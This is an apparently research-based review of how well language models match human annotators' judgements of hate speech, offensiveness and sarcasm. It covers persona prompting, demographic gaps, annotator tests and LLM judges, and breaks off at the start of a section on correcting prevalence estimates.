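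*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) provides the best evidence that the racial gap isn't just a result of small numbers. The study compared 23 open models with people's ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, and checked its comparisons of groups against human ratings matched for the number of annotators. All the base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, matched White annotators more closely than Black or Asian ones, as did most instruction-tuned models. Models also matched college-educated people best, and men and women equally well. The closer match with White than with Black annotators is therefore the best-supported of these findings, although nearly all of the evidence comes from annotators in the United States.

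### Telling a model to answer as someone else

If a model's default answers are closer to one group's, an obvious remedy is to tell it to answer as a member of another. Researchers call this persona prompting. Occhipinti and colleagues tested it by comparing the probabilities a model gave to the five possible ratings with the share of a group's members who chose each one. Their measure, the earth mover's distance, is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two match, multiplied by how far it would have to move:

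EMD = |*P*₁ − *Q*₁| + |*P*₂ − *Q*₂| + |*P*₃ − *Q*₃| + |*P*₄ − *Q*₄|

Here *P*ₖ is the model's total probability for the lowest *k* ratings and *Q*ₖ is the group's share for the same ratings. The similarity score is 1 − EMD/4, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the model's ratings and the group's are at opposite ends of the scale.

One example is a Reddit comment that swears about laws on women's bodies. Of four women, two rated it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one called it very offensive. Without a persona, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the second-highest rating. Told to answer as a woman, it gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84 per cent, which implies near agreement among women, although the four had been divided. Its distance from the women's ratings was then 1.30, for a similarity of about 0.67, hardly better than the 0.64 it had scored without a persona.

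Personas moved instruction-tuned models closer to majority groups and further from minority groups, especially for offensiveness, and combining two characteristics made this worse. These opposite shifts largely cancelled out in the average over all groups, so personas seemed to have little effect overall. The base models didn't show the same shifts, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning is a cause.

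Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, had more success with toxicity. They tested five small open models on the ratings from Kumar and colleagues' survey, using every combination of eight characteristics. Four of the five models agreed best with annotators when the prompt gave one to three characteristics, and no model did best with all eight. The highest kappa was 0.323, for Mistral 7B given LGBTQ status and political affiliation, compared with 0.276 without a persona. But the best of 255 possible combinations will often beat the baseline partly by luck. For offensiveness, tested on POPQUORN, only race helped, and only in two models.

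Giving a model a persona can also exaggerate differences between people. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) asked 293 university students and staff for their Myers-Briggs personality type and whether each of 20 tweets was hate speech. ESFPs called 67.5 per cent of the tweets hate speech, more than any other type, while ENFPs, whose type differs by one letter, called over 60 per cent hate speech. When Qwen 2.5 7B was given the same two personalities, it called all of about 20,000 tweets hate speech as an ESFP, and its labels as an ENFP differed on 63 per cent of them.

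The models in these studies had 70 billion parameters or fewer, and stronger models may imitate groups better. But researchers would still need ratings from a group's members to check the imitation, and those ratings would be better evidence of the group's view than the model's answers.

### Other countries and languages

What people consider hateful also varies between countries. *Hate Personified* (Masud, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used 1,580 English posts, each labelled by people in the United States, Britain, Australia, South Africa and Singapore. Telling Google's FlanT5-XXL which country a post came from raised its agreement with annotators from all five. GPT-3.5 remained closer to annotators in the three Western countries than to those in South Africa and Singapore. Asking a model to adopt a persona was less reliable than telling it where a post came from.

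In the same study, GPT-3.5 did much worse in Arabic and Hindi than in English. Its kappa was 0.52 with English posts and prompts, 0.14 with Arabic ones, and 0.02 with Hindi ones, which is barely above chance. These scores include a penalty for unusable answers, which made up 44 per cent of answers in Arabic and 26 per cent in Hindi. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to current models, but they show that a model with a good score in English still needs testing in the language a platform moderates.

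*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* is more recent, though most of its 17 models date from 2024 or earlier. Three graduate students labelled 5,000 Bangla comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, and the study used their majority vote as the standard. GPT-4o mini had a kappa of about 0.42 when the prompt described it as a politician. Larger models weren't reliably better than smaller ones, and none met the study's criteria for a "human-like" annotator.

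Those criteria were very strict, requiring a kappa of at least 0.85 for classification, well above what people achieved in any of the hate speech datasets described earlier. The labels also overlapped, since a threatening insult could count as offensive, harmful or violent. Scores rose when the researchers removed options. Without the same test in English, we can't tell how much of the difficulty came from the language and how much from the labels.

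The Bangla study also treats personas in the opposite way from the studies above, counting any change of label between them as bias. It told each model that it was, for example, a journalist or not a journalist. GPT-3.5 changed its label for 31 per cent of comments between those two personas, while Qwen 2.5 7B changed fewer than 1 per cent between female and not female. Stable labels are desirable if the model is applying a policy, because a rule should give the same result whoever applies it, but they are a failure if the model is supposed to represent groups that disagree.

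### Majority rule and the people attacked

A platform has to make one decision about each post. With a single written rule, users know in advance what is allowed and have something definite to challenge. Röttger and colleagues point out that large platforms already have long, detailed policies.

Labelling posts by majority vote can systematically outvote the people a post attacks. Suppose a platform draws five annotators at random from a population that is 13 per cent Black. About half of these panels will have no Black member, and only about 2 per cent will have a Black majority. Adding more annotators makes a Black majority less likely. If Black and White readers see a post differently, the majority label will nearly always follow the White readers' view. A model trained on such labels learns that view, and a high score on a test that uses them doesn't show whether the model agrees with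 Black readers.

Averaging has a similar problem. Santy and colleagues warn against the "tyranny of the mean", and one of their own examples illustrates it. They report that Asian, Black and Latino volunteers rated the post "Justice for yellow man lol" as "hate speech", while White volunteers were "not sure". Their scale scores "hate speech" as 1, "not sure" as 0 and "not hate speech" as −1. The White volunteers' ratings had a mean of 0.33 and a variance of 1.33, which is possible only if there were three volunteers and two chose "hate speech" and one "not hate speech", so none was unsure and most agreed with the other groups.

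Letting the targeted group decide isn't straightforward either, because its members disagree too. Among Black volunteers in NLPositionality, alpha for hate speech was only 0.34. Groups can also disagree with each other. One post endorsed a claim that gender equality was a "Zionist plot". It was hate speech according to the ratings from Jewish volunteers, but not according to those from Muslim volunteers. However, the dataset averages fewer than one rating per post from either group, so neither result reliably represents a community's view.

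A written policy still depends on the judgement of whoever writes it. Röttger and colleagues warn that a policy written without marginalised people can leave out minority views. A platform could draft the policy with the groups most often attacked, then have trained annotators of any background apply it. That would give those groups a say without treating each annotator as the spokesperson for a community.

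Another option is "jury learning", which Röttger and colleagues describe as a way to predict how a panel with a chosen make-up would judge a post. If Polish readers had half the seats on a jury for the plumber post, and Polish and other readers voted as they did in the example, 60 per cent of the jury would call it hateful instead of 36 per cent. The platform would have to justify whatever share of the seats it gave Polish readers, whether half or almost none.

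## Sarcasm, speaker and context

A jury would want to know who wrote "Typical Polish plumber: late, drunk and wants cash", even if half its seats were reserved for Polish readers. Many jurors might change their minds if the writer is a Polish plumber joking about his own week. The same words can have opposite meanings, and sometimes the text doesn't show which one the writer intended.

Sarcasm reverses the literal meaning, so "Lovely how quiet the street is since they moved in" can be a complaint about new neighbours. Members of a group may reclaim a slur and use it affectionately for one another, and someone may repeat a hateful line to condemn it. An ordinary label can also become abusive through repetition, according to *Language and context in cyberbullying research*, a 2026 review.

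Even a perfect reader may have to guess whether a slur is reclaimed or a compliment is sarcastic, but a post that quotes hate often shows that the writer is reporting it, as in "He told me to go back where I came from, and nobody on the bus said a word". The models in Dragomir's tests often misclassified such sentences despite this evidence, whichever definition was used.

### What the writer meant and what readers understood

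A sarcasm label can record what the writer intended or what readers perceived. For iSarcasm, a 2020 dataset of tweets, Oprea and Magdy had people label their own tweets, so it records intended sarcasm. MultiPICo, a collection of replies from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, records perceived irony, because crowd-workers judged whether each reply was ironic.

The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus includes sarcasm ratings from both speakers and observers. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes how people responded to an imagined situation, then rated their own response from 1 (not at all sarcastic) to 6 (completely sarcastic). Four to six observers rated each response on the same scale. Suppose a speaker gives their own response a 6 and the observers give it 1, 2, 2 and 3. A model that answers 2 matches the observers' average but is far from the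 speaker's rating. The observers' ratings matter more to a researcher studying how a forum feels to its users, while the speaker's rating matters more to a platform deciding whether to suspend somebody.

Readers have different thresholds for sarcasm, as they do for offence. For *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a Yoruba dataset, three annotators labelled 436 texts and called 41, 46 and 31 per cent of them sarcastic. They said afterwards that they had recognised the same cues but needed different amounts of evidence. Even if the strictest and most lenient annotators had ranked the texts identically from least to most sarcastic, their different thresholds would have limited their kappa to at most 0.69.

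### When people disagree about sarcasm too

In *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025) compared 33 people, most of them academics, with seven models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. They prompted GPT-4o in two ways, making eight model variants. Each person and variant rated 100 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5, with 25 sentences each for sentiment, political leaning, emotional intensity and sarcasm. The variants repeated the ratings on three consecutive days. This gives 2,400 model ratings, although the paper reports 19,200.

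The table gives alpha among the people and among the models. The last two columns give rough estimates, in points, of how far ratings of the same sentence lay from their average. These are calculated from the published figures as standard deviation × √(1 − alpha).

| 25 sentences each | Alpha, people | Alpha, models | Spread, people | Spread, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
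| Political leaning | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Sarcasm | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Bojić and colleagues conclude that both people and models struggled with sarcasm, but neither group's ratings were more spread out for sarcasm than for political leaning. Alpha was much lower for sarcasm mainly because the sentences got similar ratings. Raters found most of them fairly sarcastic, with an average of 3.75 from people and 3.89 from models. Llama 3.1 rated nearly all of them about 4, although the researchers had included some literal ones.

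The sentences also came without context. One example of strong sarcasm was "You've really outdone yourself this time", which would be sincere praise if the person had just baked a good cake. People were instructed to rely on the text alone, so some of their disagreement probably reflects different guesses about the situation.

These alphas measure how well people agreed with each other and how well models agreed with each other, but not whether the models agreed with the people. As with toxicity ratings, people and models can have similar averages and still disagree about individual sentences. The study therefore doesn't show how well a model recognises what people find sarcastic.

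It would have been possible to find out, despite the low human agreement. If we treat 0.25 as the reliability of one person's rating, even a perfect model would correlate with a single person at only about √0.25 = 0.5. The average of 33 people is much more reliable:

33 × 0.25 / (1 + 32 × 0.25) = 0.92,

and a perfect model could correlate with it at about √0.92 = 0.96. Disagreement among people can excuse a model's low score against one or two annotators, but not against the average of a large group.

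### The 2025 shared task

Learning With Disagreements is a shared task, in which research teams compete on the same data. Leonardelli and colleagues organised the 2025 edition, which attracted 15 teams and included MultiPICo and the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus. For each text, teams could predict the spread of people's answers, each annotator's answer, or both.

The organisers scored predicted spreads of sarcasm ratings by Wasserstein distance, another name for the earth mover's distance that Occhipinti and colleagues used for personas. In one example, Steve says "hi!" and the response is "hi". Four people rated the response's sarcasm 1, 1, 2 and 3. If a system predicts that everyone will choose 1, a quarter of the probability has to move one point and another quarter two points, so the distance is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.75. If it predicts that everyone will choose 6, the distance is 4.25,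 whereas exact-match scoring would count both predictions as equally wrong.

For irony, a yes-or-no question, they used the Manhattan distance, which adds the gaps for "yes" and "no". This equals twice the gap between the predicted and actual share of "yes" votes. The table converts the scores into points on the sarcasm scale and percentages. Lower scores are better.

| | Winning system | Same common answer every time | Random answers |
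|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of sarcasm ratings | 0.75 points | 1.17 points | 1.54 points |
| One person's sarcasm rating | 0.8 points | 1.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Share of "ironic" votes | 21 percentage points | 26 percentage points | 34 percentage points |
| One person's irony answer | 29% wrong | 32% wrong | 50% wrong |

The winning system did much better than a baseline that always gives the same answer on sarcasm, but only a little better on irony. No other team significantly beat this baseline at predicting individual people's irony labels. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators (506) made this harder.

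*Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the winning system, a language model that received examples of how a particular annotator had labelled other texts. Those examples greatly improved its predictions, while annotators' demographic details made hardly any difference, which fits Alipour and colleagues' results. But every annotator in the test data was also in the training data, so the results don't show how well such a system would predict a new annotator's labels.

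### Newer tests of models

Models score from 15 to 99 per cent on recent tests of sarcasm and implied meaning. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers decided which answers were right.

For *Language models achieve human-level sarcasm detection*, Tamás, Lengyel and Ligeti-Nagy wrote 56 short stories in two versions with the same closing remark, which the context made sincere in one and sarcastic in the other. Some pairs differed by only one word, such as "slowly" and "quickly". On the 224 questions about sarcasm, OpenAI's o3 was right 93.3 per cent of the time, people 91.5 per cent and GPT-4 84.8 per cent. The gap between o3 and people was four answers, and Tamás and colleagues say their human sample, a few non-native speakers of English, is too small to show that o3 is better than people. The result is still good evidence that o3 could use context when the story supplied it.

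*DRInQ* (2026) also varies the context around a remark, but it tests implied meaning in general and uses people's consensus as the standard. The average annotator matched that consensus 89 per cent of the time, while most of the 12 models scored around 60 per cent. Models tended to choose a meaning that was possible but too strong. For example, where people took a remark to mean "I will help you, don't worry", models chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself". A moderation model with the same tendency would find insults in posts that most readers consider harmless.

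The lowest scores come from *CEI* (2026), which covers five kinds of indirect speech. Seven models averaged 15.2 per cent on sarcasm, their worst result, although people agreed more about sarcasm than about the other four kinds. *CEI* infers that models' errors don't simply reflect human uncertainty. The order of the results supports this, but even on sarcasm human agreement reached a kappa of only 0.25, so the labels are an unreliable standard. Models did better on deflection (21.2 per cent), but human agreement there was only 0.06, so we can learn very little about a model from whether it matches those labels.

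The highest scores come from a test with no disputed posts. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) tested 59 models on sorting 1,000 invented social media posts about research into five categories, such as praise, critique and sarcasm. The best cheap models matched the reference labels 97 to 99 per cent of the time, while the tiny Llama 3.2 3B matched them 4 per cent of the time on the hard sarcastic posts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and a post got a label only if those two and Claude Opus 4.1 all agreed on it. Haman then checked every label and notes that the results apply to clear cases. The results show that cheap models can read sarcasm as larger models do, but they don't measure how often either would match a group of readers.

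All three 2026 tests appeared before the strongest current models, which may well do better on *DRInQ* and *CEI*. But a higher *CEI* score would be hard to interpret without more annotators per text.

### Who is using the slur

Judging a reclaimed slur usually requires knowing who is speaking. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) introduced a dataset built from 109 sentence templates in which people use LGBTQ+ slurs without contempt. Gender-queer annotators scored how harmful each sentence would be depending on the speaker, so the same words could have two correct labels. The researchers tested five models, and USC Viterbi's article about the work, *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024), reports that models routinely mislabel reclaimed slurs.

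Moderation systems also differ in how much weight they give to a slur. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Perspective, on 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups, some named neutrally and some by a slur. Some systems flagged a slur even in a positive sentence, while others judged the sentence as a whole, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*. Neither approach is clearly wrong, because a sentence that praises a group but calls it by a slur may be friendly from a member and insulting from an outsider, and the artificial sentences had no speaker.

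### Davidson's conjoint experiment

Thomas Davidson, who led the 2017 study that separated hate from offence, tested whether models take the speaker into account as people do. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (Davidson, 2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several features of an item at random and ask people to choose between items. Because the features vary independently, the other differences average out, and researchers can estimate the effect of each feature.

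The items were images that looked like posts on X. Davidson varied these features:

- **Slur:** none, a generic insult, a sexist, homophobic or racist slur, a reclaimed version of the racist slur, or a slur against white people
- **Swearing:** with or without an added swear word
- **Author:** a Black or white man or woman, shown by name and photo, or an anonymous account
- **Topic:** sports, politics, entertainment, work or everyday life
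- **Reactions:** a reply that agreed, a reply that disagreed or no reply, and few or many likes

With ten versions of each topic and each type of author, this made 210,000 different posts. Davidson showed random pairs to 1,854 U.S. adults, along with a short hate speech policy taken from X, and asked which post in each pair was more likely to violate the policy. The models received the same pairs and policy.

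The invented figures below show how often people might choose a post as the likelier violation.

| Author | Reclaimed slur | No slur |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 45% | 25% |
| White | 60% | 25% |

The speaker's race would shift judgments by 15 percentage points on posts with the reclaimed slur and not at all on posts without a slur. If a model's choices showed the same pattern, it would be treating the speaker's race as people do. An ordinary agreement score couldn't show this, because a model can match most labels by reacting to the slur alone.

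Davidson found that larger, more advanced models made context-sensitive choices that closely matched people's. In an earlier preprint, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, for example, GPT-4o took the author's race into account when it judged racist language and reclaimed slurs, much as human annotators did.

Biases remained, especially in smaller models. Some were lexical, with particular words influencing the decision too much, as swear words did in Ye and colleagues' tests. Others were demographic, with the author's apparent race or gender affecting the decision. Some models responded especially strongly to profile photos. Prompts could make models more sensitive to context but couldn't remove that sensitivity, which is a problem for a platform that wants to apply the same rule to every author.

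An effect of the speaker's race is a bias if the model should apply a policy that ignores the speaker, but proper use of context if the model should match people's judgements. Either way, profile photos are weak evidence of who someone is, since anyone can upload a stranger's face and many accounts are anonymous.

A model's choice between two posts also shows only which one it rates as worse. A model that would remove both and a model that would remove neither can make the same choice, so the experiment tests whether models rank posts as people do, but not whether their thresholds for removal match people's.

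### Thinking longer about the same pairs

In a second paper, *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, Davidson (2025) used the pairs to compare how much effort people and models put into a decision. Davidson measured how many seconds people took to click on an answer and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the reasoning models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 generated before answering. The analysis covered 29,664 pairs.

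All three models tended to reason longer about pairs that took people longer to judge. When a model's reasoning was one standard deviation longer, people took just over a second more, compared with a median of 11.2 seconds. If both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took about 4.5 seconds longer, and the models' reasoning grew by more than one standard deviation. Without the most obvious difference between the posts, people and models had to use weaker clues. In its reasoning, Gemini often wrote that both posts broke the policy, then discussed matters such as the author's identity or the topic.

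Davidson suggests that a platform could send human moderators the posts that a model reasons about at length. The evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing pairs of posts, while platforms usually judge one post at a time. Two posts can be hard to choose between even when each is easy to judge alone. People were among their slowest when neither post was offensive, and moderators do not need to see such posts. To support the proposal, researchers would need to show that models reason longer about single posts on which people disagree.

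### When annotators and model both lack the context

In most of the datasets described so far, the annotators and the model saw a post without its thread or its author's profile. If both have to guess, their agreement shows only that they guess alike, and they may be wrong.

Suppose 100 posts contain the same slur. In 70 of them, a member of the group it targets is greeting a friend, and in the other 30, an outsider is attacking somebody. Annotators who see only the text label all 100 hateful. A model given only the text does the same and scores 100 per cent against their labels, although 70 of those labels are wrong. A second model, also given the authors' profiles and the threads, classifies every post correctly but scores 30 per cent because it disagrees with the 70 wrong labels.

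More annotators wouldn't help, because they would all lack the same facts. A high kappa between them wouldn't be reassuring either, since people who share an assumption tend to agree. The labels are still valid for one purpose, predicting how strangers will react to a post they see on its own, such as in a shared screenshot.

A test that compares a model with people is also hard to interpret when only one side has the context. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Sarcastic Speech Annotation in Sarcasm Detection* (2025), GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 0.67 against the human labels in MUStARD++, a set of clips from television shows. GPT-4o had only the text, so some of its errors may come from missing the actors' voices and faces. Sarcasm in such clips can be subtle even for people. When four trained annotators sorted 690 sarcastic lines from an earlier version of the dataset into seven types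 for *Sarc7* (2025), they had the most trouble with the deadpan, polite and brooding ones.

*Language and context in cyberbullying research* recommends that future datasets keep the thread, the times of posts, the history between speaker and target, and the audience's response, with safeguards for privacy. It also recommends separate labels for quotation, irony and humour. Researchers who can't collect all this for a whole dataset could start with a few hundred posts. People and the model would each label every post twice, first from the text alone and then with its thread and author. If people change their labels on 40 posts and the model changes its labels on the same 40, it is using the context much as they do. If the model changes none, its agreement with people on the bare text is weak evidence of how it would handle those posts on a platform.

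## What agreement with human labels can establish

Researchers and developers draw at least four conclusions from a model's agreement with human labels on the bare text. The agreement is better evidence for some of these than for others, and each depends on something the score doesn't measure.

| Claim | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| The model matches these labels | The statistic suits the data, and the model didn't see the labels in training |
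| It can replace an annotator | The annotators are a suitable standard, and new posts resemble the tested ones |
| It can rank systems or estimate how common hate is | Its errors don't favour one system, group or answer |
| It shares people's values and will act on them | Its answers about what is harmful also guide what it does |

### Matching these labels

In *RTP-LX* (2025), de Wynter, Watts and colleagues had ten language models rate toxic prompts in 28 languages for eight kinds of harm. Llama Guard ranked first by how often it gave exactly the same answer as people, but nearly last by weighted kappa, which allows for chance and near misses. It almost never reported harm in harmless text, so it may have answered "no harm" nearly everywhere and been right wherever a particular harm was absent. Many of the models also treated a three-point scale as if it had two points, reporting harm as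 either absent or explicit and overlooking harm that depended on context.

A model may also match human labels because they were in its training data. Developers train language models on text from the internet, and datasets such as HateXplain have been online for years. Memorised labels would raise a model's score on a public test without helping it judge new posts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* acknowledges this risk for two of its datasets.

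There is little direct evidence that leakage has raised scores on hate speech. Llama 3's good results on HateCheck without a definition are consistent with leakage, but they could have other causes. There is also some evidence against large-scale memorisation, because no model passed Omar and colleagues' replacement test on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus with the default prompt. The corpus has long been public, and a model that had memorised the annotators' answers might be expected to pass.

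New human labels are the best protection against memorised answers. Hakimi and colleagues collected their TikTok comments partly to avoid texts already in models' training data. Some of the comments may still have been in that data, but the annotators' labels were new. For *RTP-LX*, translators adapted English prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally, which makes memorised answers less useful.

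### The alternative annotator test

A model can match labels fairly well and still do worse than the person it would replace, so the fair comparison is with a member of the panel. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* turns that comparison into a yes-or-no decision. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 texts, and researchers then follow these steps:

1. Set one annotator aside.
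2. For each text, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the person set aside.
3. Calculate how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's (ρ_model), and how often the person's is at least as high as the model's (ρ_person). Ties count for both.
4. Test whether ρ_model is significantly greater than ρ_person − ε, where ε (epsilon) is an allowance for the higher cost of human labels.
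5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The paper sets the allowance ε at 0.1 for crowd-workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. This allowance can decide whether a model passes. Suppose the model is closer to the other annotators on 12 of 100 comments, a crowd-worker is closer on 10, and they tie on 78. Then ρ_model is 0.90 and ρ_person is 0.88. A lead of two comments is too small to show that the model is better (*p* = 0.34). But with the allowance, the model only has to beat 0.88 − 0.10 = 0.78, and it does (*p* = 0.006). A pass therefore means that the model is probably not much worse than a person, which is a weaker claim than that it is as good.

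The test also favours the majority. The paper proves that a model which always gives the majority's label gets the highest possible score. A model that gave the labels of a minority of annotators would score badly, however well it represented them. The paper suggests a modified test for researchers who want to protect minority opinions.

With the right prompt, at least one of the six models passed on nine of the paper's ten datasets. None of the datasets concerned hate speech, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are now out of date.

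Omar and colleagues ran their version of the test on newer models, which passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings across 20 datasets with the default prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. On Measuring Hate Speech, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash came closest to passing with the default prompt. Replacing one of three human labels with either model's lowered alpha from 0.53 to 0.50. The test allows disagreement (1 − alpha) to grow by a tenth, so the lower limit for alpha was 0.53 − 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.48. Both models stayed above that limit and failed only because a sample of 300 comments left too much uncertainty, so a larger sample might have reversed the result.

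A model can also pass overall but fail for one group. Omar and colleagues tested models on DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. Four models passed when the panels were drawn from all the annotators, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

A test that compares models with people cannot detect mistakes that both make, and nobody has an answer key for offensiveness. Omar and colleagues could check their test against known correct answers on only one dataset, which consisted of labelled photographs. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person on that dataset, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

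### Three models that could not replace a person

In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) asked three small models whether posts contained hate speech. The table shows each model's kappa with the human majority and how well one person agreed with the other two.

| | DETESTS (Spanish) | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
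| Mistral Nemo | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek R1 (8B version) | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Majority of the three models | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

These three models were clearly unfit to replace an annotator, but the scores are a poor measure of what language models can do. Piot and colleagues compressed the models to save computing power and gave them no definition of hate speech. The models had to answer "True" or "False" immediately, so DeepSeek, a reasoning model, couldn't reason first. Posts that HateXplain's annotators had labelled offensive counted as not hateful, which penalised any model that applied a broader definition of hate speech.

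A majority vote among the three models did worse than Nemo alone. The DeepSeek model is a retrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the two often gave the same answer, so their votes were not independent and together they could outvote Nemo.

Piot and colleagues also used a measure designed for subjective questions, which they call cross-rater reliability. It comes from *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021), which compares two groups who have labelled the same items. The measure starts with κₓ, the chance-corrected agreement between members of one group and members of the other. It then allows for disagreement within each group:

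normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(κ_people × κ_models).

Dividing helps because raters who answer erratically can't agree strongly with anyone, so a low κₓ may reflect their noise rather than a real difference between the groups.

Suppose agreement between people and models (κₓ) is 0.12, agreement among people is 0.50 and agreement among models is 0.25. The normalised score is 0.12 / √(0.50 × 0.25) = 0.34. If agreement among models were 0.80, the score would be 0.19. Less consistent models therefore get a higher score for the same agreement with people.

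Piot and colleagues report normalised scores of 0.36 to 0.41 and conclude that the models partly reproduced human patterns. Much of the apparent improvement comes from the models' low agreement with one another, which averaged between 0.17 and 0.24. That disagreement was partly systematic, so adding more models would not average it all out. On HateXplain, for example, Nemo flagged far too many posts, while the other two missed many hateful ones. When Piot and colleagues measured agreement among the models with Fleiss' kappa instead, it was slightly below zero on two datasets. The normalised score would be undefined for those values, because the formula would require the square root of a negative number.

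### Replacing the people who label training data

Language models can replace people more easily in labeling training data than in setting the standard, because a large number of training labels can make up for some errors. Hakimi and colleagues trained a German classifier on 24,774 of GPT-5.2's labels and reached a macro-F1 of 0.77, compared with 0.73 with 3,800 human labels. Two of the three other classifiers they tried also did better with GPT-5.2's labels.

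Hakimi and colleagues still needed human labels to find this out, because they used macro-F1 to measure how well each classifier matched people. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels had confidence above 90 per cent in 11 to 30 per cent of their errors, compared with 2 to 14 per cent for those trained on human labels. If a platform sends only low-confidence posts to moderators, more of these errors will escape review.

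### Ranking systems with an unreliable judge

A model can fail as an annotator and still rank other systems correctly. Piot and colleagues tested this by simulating progressively worse classifiers, randomly reversing a growing share of the human majority labels. They ranked these classifiers by F1 against the human labels, and again against each model's labels.

The rankings were compared using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Nemo scored 0.95 or 0.96 on all three datasets, although its kappa with people was only about 0.3. Llama scored between 0.79 and 0.93.

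The reason is easiest to see with accuracy. Suppose a judge matches people on a proportion *a* of posts and a classifier matches them on a proportion *q*. If their errors are unrelated, the classifier matches the judge when both are right or both are wrong:

match with judge = *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*) = (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*q*.

A classifier's measured score rises with its true accuracy, *q*, whenever the judge is right more than half the time. A judge with an accuracy of 65 per cent would give scores of 62, 59 and 56 per cent to classifiers whose true accuracies are 90, 80 and 70 per cent. The order is correct, but the scores are far too low. Gaps of 10 points have also shrunk to 3, so researchers would need many more posts to tell two similar classifiers apart. In the simulations, F1 based on Llama's labels was also too low, by 0.34 to 0.36 on average.

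DeepSeek's tau fell to 0.42 on HateXplain and −0.75 on Measuring Hate Speech, where it ranked the worse classifiers higher. Its labels on Measuring Hate Speech were almost unrelated to people's, and in that situation a worse classifier can get a higher F1 by flagging more posts. Suppose 250 of 1,000 posts are hateful and a judge flags 100 at random. A perfect classifier flags 250 posts and shares about 25 flags with the judge, for an F1 of 0.14. A classifier that gets 40 per cent of posts wrong flags 450 and shares about 45, for an F1 of 0.16.

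Even a much better judge can rank the classifiers in the wrong order if it shares errors with one of them. In this invented example, the judge mislabels 20 of 100 posts.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors according to people | 15 | 20 |
| Errors that the judge also makes | 3 | 15 |
| Accuracy according to people | 85% | 80% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 71% | 90% |

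B might share the judge's errors because both treat swearing as a sign of hate, or because its developers trained it on the judge's labels. Piot and colleagues simulated classifiers that made random errors, so their experiment couldn't have detected this problem. They rightly advise checking the ranking against human labels on the dataset in question, which matters most when real classifiers perform similarly. The choice of judge also needs care, since forced-choice scores can favour the wrong judge.

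### Estimating how common hate is

When researchers estimate how much hate a collection contains, false alarms and misses can cancel out, but they didn't in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers repeated an earlier study by prompting nine language models to write about 34 identity groups, which produced 16,524 outputs. GPT-5-mini labelled each one hateful, not hateful or a refusal, and the researchers compared its labels with human ones on 900 outputs.

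GPT-5-mini matched people on 87.6 per cent of the sample. This figure is slightly inflated because it includes outputs for which GPT-5-mini gave no valid answer and a person supplied the label. GPT-5-mini called 59 outputs hateful that people had not, and missed 19 that they had. As a result, it found 275 hateful outputs (30.6 per cent) where people found 235 (26.1 per cent), a difference of 4.4 points. If it had made 39 errors in each direction, its accuracy would have been the same, but its count of hateful outputs would have matched people's.

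The same tendency appeared in the original study's dataset, where GPT-5-mini added 748 hateful labels and dropped 299, raising the share of hateful labels by 5.7 percentage points. Low thresholds like those that Sachdeva and Boudol measured in other models would produce this pattern.

The errors also varied by the model being judged. GPT-5-mini disagreed with people on 36 of 100 outputs from OPT, an old model from Meta, mostly by calling harmless text hateful. It made no errors on outputs from GPT-5-nano. Its counts would therefore make OPT look worse than it is compared with GPT-5-nano. In the original study, people labelled 310 of OPT's outputs hateful. In the new one, GPT-5-mini labelled 742 hateful. Some of that increase may come from the change of judge.

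### Correcting the estimate

Researchers can correct a biased estimate if people label a random sample of the same texts:

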